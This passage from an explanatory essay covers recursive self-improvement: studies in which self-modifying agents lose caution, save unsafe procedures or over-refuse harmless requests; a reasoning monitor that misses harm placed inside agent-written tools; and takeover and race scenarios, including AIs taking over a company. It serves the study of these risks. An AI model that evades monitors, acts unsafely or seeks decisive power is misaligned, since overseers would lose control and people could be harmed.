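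The agents' memories were full of examples of how to complete a task but had none of when to refuse one. A self-improving system could plausibly lose its caution this way without acquiring a bad goal. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, the agents did less harm but also began to refuse harmless requests. In most runs the harm rose early and then levelled off, but in runs of more than 800 steps it was still getting worse.

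Later studies compared agents that modify themselves with otherwise identical agents that don't. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) had AI personal assistants rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools while handling a fictional user's email, health records and money. On later tasks, the self-modified assistants completed 47% of the work, compared with 36% for the unchanged ones. The self-modified assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged ones failed none.

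That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the changed one would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the changed assistants failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. This comparison is fairer, but its tests also came from that search, so the difference on ordinary tests could be even smaller.

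In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone does try to corrupt the agent. Half of the tasks their agents learned from were malicious. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures for later use, and in 15 of them the agent later did harm during a harmless task in a new session, even though the malicious instruction was no longer present. Checking each procedure when the agent saved it and again just before the agent used it cut this later harm from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0% for one of the agents.

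Most of these agents changed only their notes, tools or instructions, which people can read, delete or restore from a backup. Changes to the model's weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had invented. The models became steadily less safe as the training went on, although the problems contained nothing overtly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

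Unlike the agents that Omohundro and Everitt's team described, the agents in these experiments didn't check changes against their present goals. Their designers rewarded them only for getting work done. Being able to modify themselves doesn't by itself make today's systems careful, though a more capable system might be more careful.

For now, self-modifying assistants need outside checks. Das and colleagues had a monitor read the assistants' written reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault lay in an assistant's instructions or memory, but only 55% when it lay in a tool the assistant had written. In those cases the reasoning could look safe because the harm happened inside the tool.

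## Whether the first system gains a lasting advantage

An outside check works only while someone is strong enough to enforce it. The third step of the argument is that the first system may get so far ahead that nobody can enforce one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to take complete control of the world.

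The holder of such an advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to stop others from building their own. Its arsenal may have been too small for that, but its leaders also had moral and political reasons to hold back. Bostrom suspected that an AI with a definite goal would have fewer such reasons.

A lead in AI becomes decisive only if the leader turns it into power over people, money, weapons or computers before its rivals catch up or intervene. Bostrom therefore expected a lot to depend on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, but if it takes decades, several probably will.

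### Why a lead may not become power

Rivals can copy a good deal of the leading company's work without stealing anything, by reading its papers, hiring its staff and training their own models on its model's answers. The company can limit this by publishing less and by selling access to its model while keeping the weights secret. But just knowing that a method works gives a rival a better idea of where to look.

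Theft could end a lead in models overnight, because a trained model is a set of files that will run on any suitable computers. The thief would still need as many chips as the leader to run as many copies. If the leader can run ten million copies and the thief only one million, the leader's research may stay ahead.

Leading AI companies also depend on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. When these suppliers improve their products, the leader's rivals can buy the improved versions too, much as Hanson expects of innovations in general. Governments can stop the suppliers from selling to a particular company or country.

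Physical work takes time as well. Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, in a passage that Conitzer quotes, argues that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". It expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people, however fast AI research goes. Conitzer doubts that anyone knows this. He imagines three levels that a runaway might reach:

1. AI gets far better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, but rarely acts outside computers.
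2. AI runs factories and builds robots, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. AI acts on ideas that people can't grasp, and asking them for advice would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Slow factories would protect rivals most at the first level, but even there, a system that could break into its rivals' computers might hold them back without building anything.

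Rivals can act before a growing lead becomes decisive. They might pool their research, cut off the leader's supply of chips or sabotage its data centres. But they have to notice the lead and agree on a response in time.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A delay is more dangerous the faster capability grows. If capability doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *d* months ahead is 2^(*d*/*T*) times as capable as its rival.

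| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a four-month lead | Lead needed for a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 48 months |
| 2 months | 4 times | 8 months |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4 months |

The third step of the argument depends on the first, because four months hardly matter at the slowest of these speeds but could matter enormously at the fastest.

If growth accelerates, the same four-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability over time. In the earlier example, the growth exponent is 1.3 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If a rival follows the same curve four months later, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the rival at the start, 3.9 times as capable after ten doublings, and 39 times as capable two months before the singularity. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all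 outcome more likely.

The gap closes again if capability approaches a ceiling, since the rival gets there only four months after the leader. Even while the gap is wide, the rival will reach the leader's present capability in four months unless something stops it. The advantage is decisive only if the leader can use those months to stop the rival from following.

A large lead can matter less than it sounds if it is only in how efficiently the AI uses computing power. If the leader's AI is 16 times as efficient, a rival with 16 times as many chips can run as many AI researchers as the leader.

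### Kokotajlo's argument that slow growth could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain such an advantage even if Christiano is right that growth will be gradual. Kokotajlo took Christiano to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that, in this scenario, a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

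Kokotajlo began with military history. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910. In chess, a player with that lead wins about 90% of the time. He also pointed out that new kinds of ship had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that several countries since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times it would be about four months.

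Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get such a lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, which is what Hanson's imaginary company would have had to do. Every project can use whatever the others publish. If the leading project keeps its own discoveries secret, it has access to more ideas than any rival.

England tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He doubted that spies and leaks would become 10 to 100 times as effective just because research was faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. A secretive project could also survive without selling much. He noted that DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered.

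Kokotajlo himself gives the best reply in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains access to 100 new ideas a month. The rival needs three months to reach the leader's current total. If research becomes ten times as fast and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a month, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of only nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

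He compares two projects that share nothing with each other to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is represented by a wind that pushes both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from this wind, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks.

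The same correction applies to the table. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and the leader is four months ahead, which makes it 1.26 times as capable as its rival. Shared discoveries then speed up both systems until capability doubles every month. If those discoveries multiply both systems' capability by the same factor, the leader is still 1.26 times as capable, but its lead has shrunk to ten days. It gets a 16-fold advantage only if it stays four months ahead, which depends on most of its speed coming from its own secret work.

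Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive lead. But he thought a single company could probably still gain one by doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A self-improvement loop inside one company could produce that concentration, because the company's own models would be speeding up its research.

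He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, though Christiano doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could take control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He usually imagines a company that its own AIs have already taken over.

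### How long leads have lasted

So far the lead has changed often. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from then until June 2026. In that period, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

These numbers make individual companies' leads look shorter than they were, because Epoch measures each model's lead separately. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company held first place for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any improvement in the estimated score as a new lead, even if it is within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is practically a tie.

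Models whose weights anyone can download are further behind, but not by much. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Epoch counts an open model as caught up once the older leading model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the older one, the lag is six months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

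The true gap may be larger than public tests show, because open models tend to do worse on private ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In hacking, which might help a leader hold back its rivals, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open model was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten.

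A rival that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* lists the open model GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind in hacking. Yet the model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

An eight-point ECI lead doesn't seem to give an overwhelming advantage in research today. It would roughly double research productivity, on the generous estimate of 9% more per point. A rival with enough extra chips or staff could make up for that.

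These figures give a rough idea of how big a lead might be when a loop begins to accelerate, but they are less useful for predicting what happens next. If capability doubles every year, a seven-week lead makes the leader's system only 1.1 times as capable as its rival's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's system is about three times as capable. The figures also come from a period when companies regularly released their best models, which gave rivals something to study. A company whose best model was speeding up its own research would have more reason to keep that model to itself. Epoch already warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its measurements may miss part of their lead.

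Leads could also stay short. Several companies are automating their research at the same time, so a rival might start its own self-improvement loop only weeks after the leader. A leader that sold nothing would also lose the revenue it needs for more chips. The seven-week figure is a median over 17 changes in the lead, though, and one unusually long lead at the wrong time could be enough for a lasting advantage.

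### How a race affects caution

A developer that expects the first system to gain a lasting advantage has a reason to skip safety work that would slow development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

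A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers losing the race as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, it is slightly more likely to win, which is worth more to it when enmity is high. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

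*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. At this point no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as half the range of capability:

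| Teams | Enmity *e* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safer when there are fewer teams, when there is less enmity between them and, less obviously, when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak may take more risks, and so may a leader that sees a strong rival close behind. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. At that level, the second team would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster if enmity is 1, but only 40% if enmity is 0.5.

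Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But in their model, extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which may not be true of some safety work, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful. Finally, it assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome. If a lead doesn't last, a team loses less by coming second, which works like a lower value of *e*.

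### Whether to start at all

Conitzer's game, from November 2026, is about an earlier decision. Two players, who may be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1 for itself and causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. A player gains nothing from the other's success. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed:

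| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
| *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At *r* = 1/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both prefer the result to neither starting. At *r* = 3/4, each still does better by starting, but they end up with −1/2 each instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. At *r* = 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does, because it harms the player more than it benefits them. If the two players' risks add together, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

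The last row assumes instead that either every self-improving AI would end humanity or none would, and that nobody knows which. A second one then adds no danger. If *r* is 3/2 and the other player has already started, a player does better to start too, getting −1/2 instead of −3/2. If the other player holds back, holding back is better. Both players starting and both holding back are therefore equilibria, so the players face a coordination problem of the kind game theorists call a stag hunt.

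Conitzer compares AI companies deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn all of it down, so neither gains anything by sitting in the dark while the other lights candles. He thinks it would be crazy for both to end up lighting candles, and that the most likely explanation would be habit. The tenants have always lit small candles safely, and they carry on when only big ones are available. AI companies might likewise start recursive self-improvement because everyone has always pushed ahead with the next system.

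The difference matters for any agreement to hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at *r* = 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by cheating even when it is certain that the other will comply, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the coordination problem, trust is enough. A player should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 1/*r*, which is two-thirds when *r* is 3/2. The more dangerous both players think the technology is, the less they have to trust each other. If *r* were 10, any chance above 10% would be enough.

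Players may disagree about the danger. A player who thinks *r* is 1/4 will start in either version of the game. If the players' risks aren't cumulative, a second player who thinks *r* is 3/2 should then start too, so one optimist can set off a race that the other player considers disastrous.

Conitzer's game also leaves out the fear of being dominated, because each player's payoff from the other's success is zero. Suppose instead that a player loses an extra amount by falling behind when the other starts alone. If that loss is more than 1/2, then even when the risks add up and *r* is 3/2, a player does better by starting if the other does. The belief that the first system gains a lasting advantage can therefore create a race that no one would otherwise have reason to join.

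### Getting there first, deterring rivals or slowing together

People who accept that the first system might dominate draw opposite conclusions. Some want a careful developer to build that system first. Anthropic has defended its frontier work in roughly this way, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. In 2019 Kokotajlo hoped that a project with a safe AI would refrain from taking over the world and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

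A lead can also give a developer time to be careful. If capability doubles every month, a developer that is four months ahead can spend three of them on testing and still be twice as capable as its rival. In the race model, too, a leader whose lead is known chooses more safety when the lead is larger.

But every developer can think of itself as the careful one, and each one that speeds up to get ahead leaves the others less time to work on safety. The plan also fails if the careful developer doesn't know how to make its system safe. Even if it does, everyone else has to trust it not to abuse its power.

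Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival and would sabotage it, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from bidding for dominance. The three writers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

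The main attraction of deterrence is that it can work without trust between rivals, but each must be able to see what the others are doing. Satellites can spot a huge new data centre but not a better training method, and a runaway driven by software could happen on chips that are already in place. A country might also attack because of a false alarm, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. The faster capability grows, the more a short lead matters, so countries would have to decide faster and with less evidence at the time when a mistake would do the most harm.

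The remaining option is for everyone to slow down together. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for this in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

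The US government has not required anyone to slow down. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. The channel and the dialogue could help each country learn what the other is doing, but they don't limit the pace of research.

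Opponents of slowing down argue that some developers may refuse or cheat, and the careful ones would lose their lead. Those who think *r* is small also object that delay would postpone medicines and other benefits. Supporters answer that companies and countries can agree to slow down only if they can check on one another.

Kokotajlo now supports an arrangement of this sort. In *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with others and that a Lawfare podcast discusses, the United States and China are so open about their AI research that neither has to race. The plan doesn't necessarily contradict the race model, where more information makes teams take more risks, because teams in that model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

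An agreement is easier to reach while a lead of a few months gives little advantage, because the leader gives up less and nobody is yet close to dominance. Stan quotes a September 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

The parties would also have to agree on when to proceed. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some members wanted better protection against hacking first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. Another suggested condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes.
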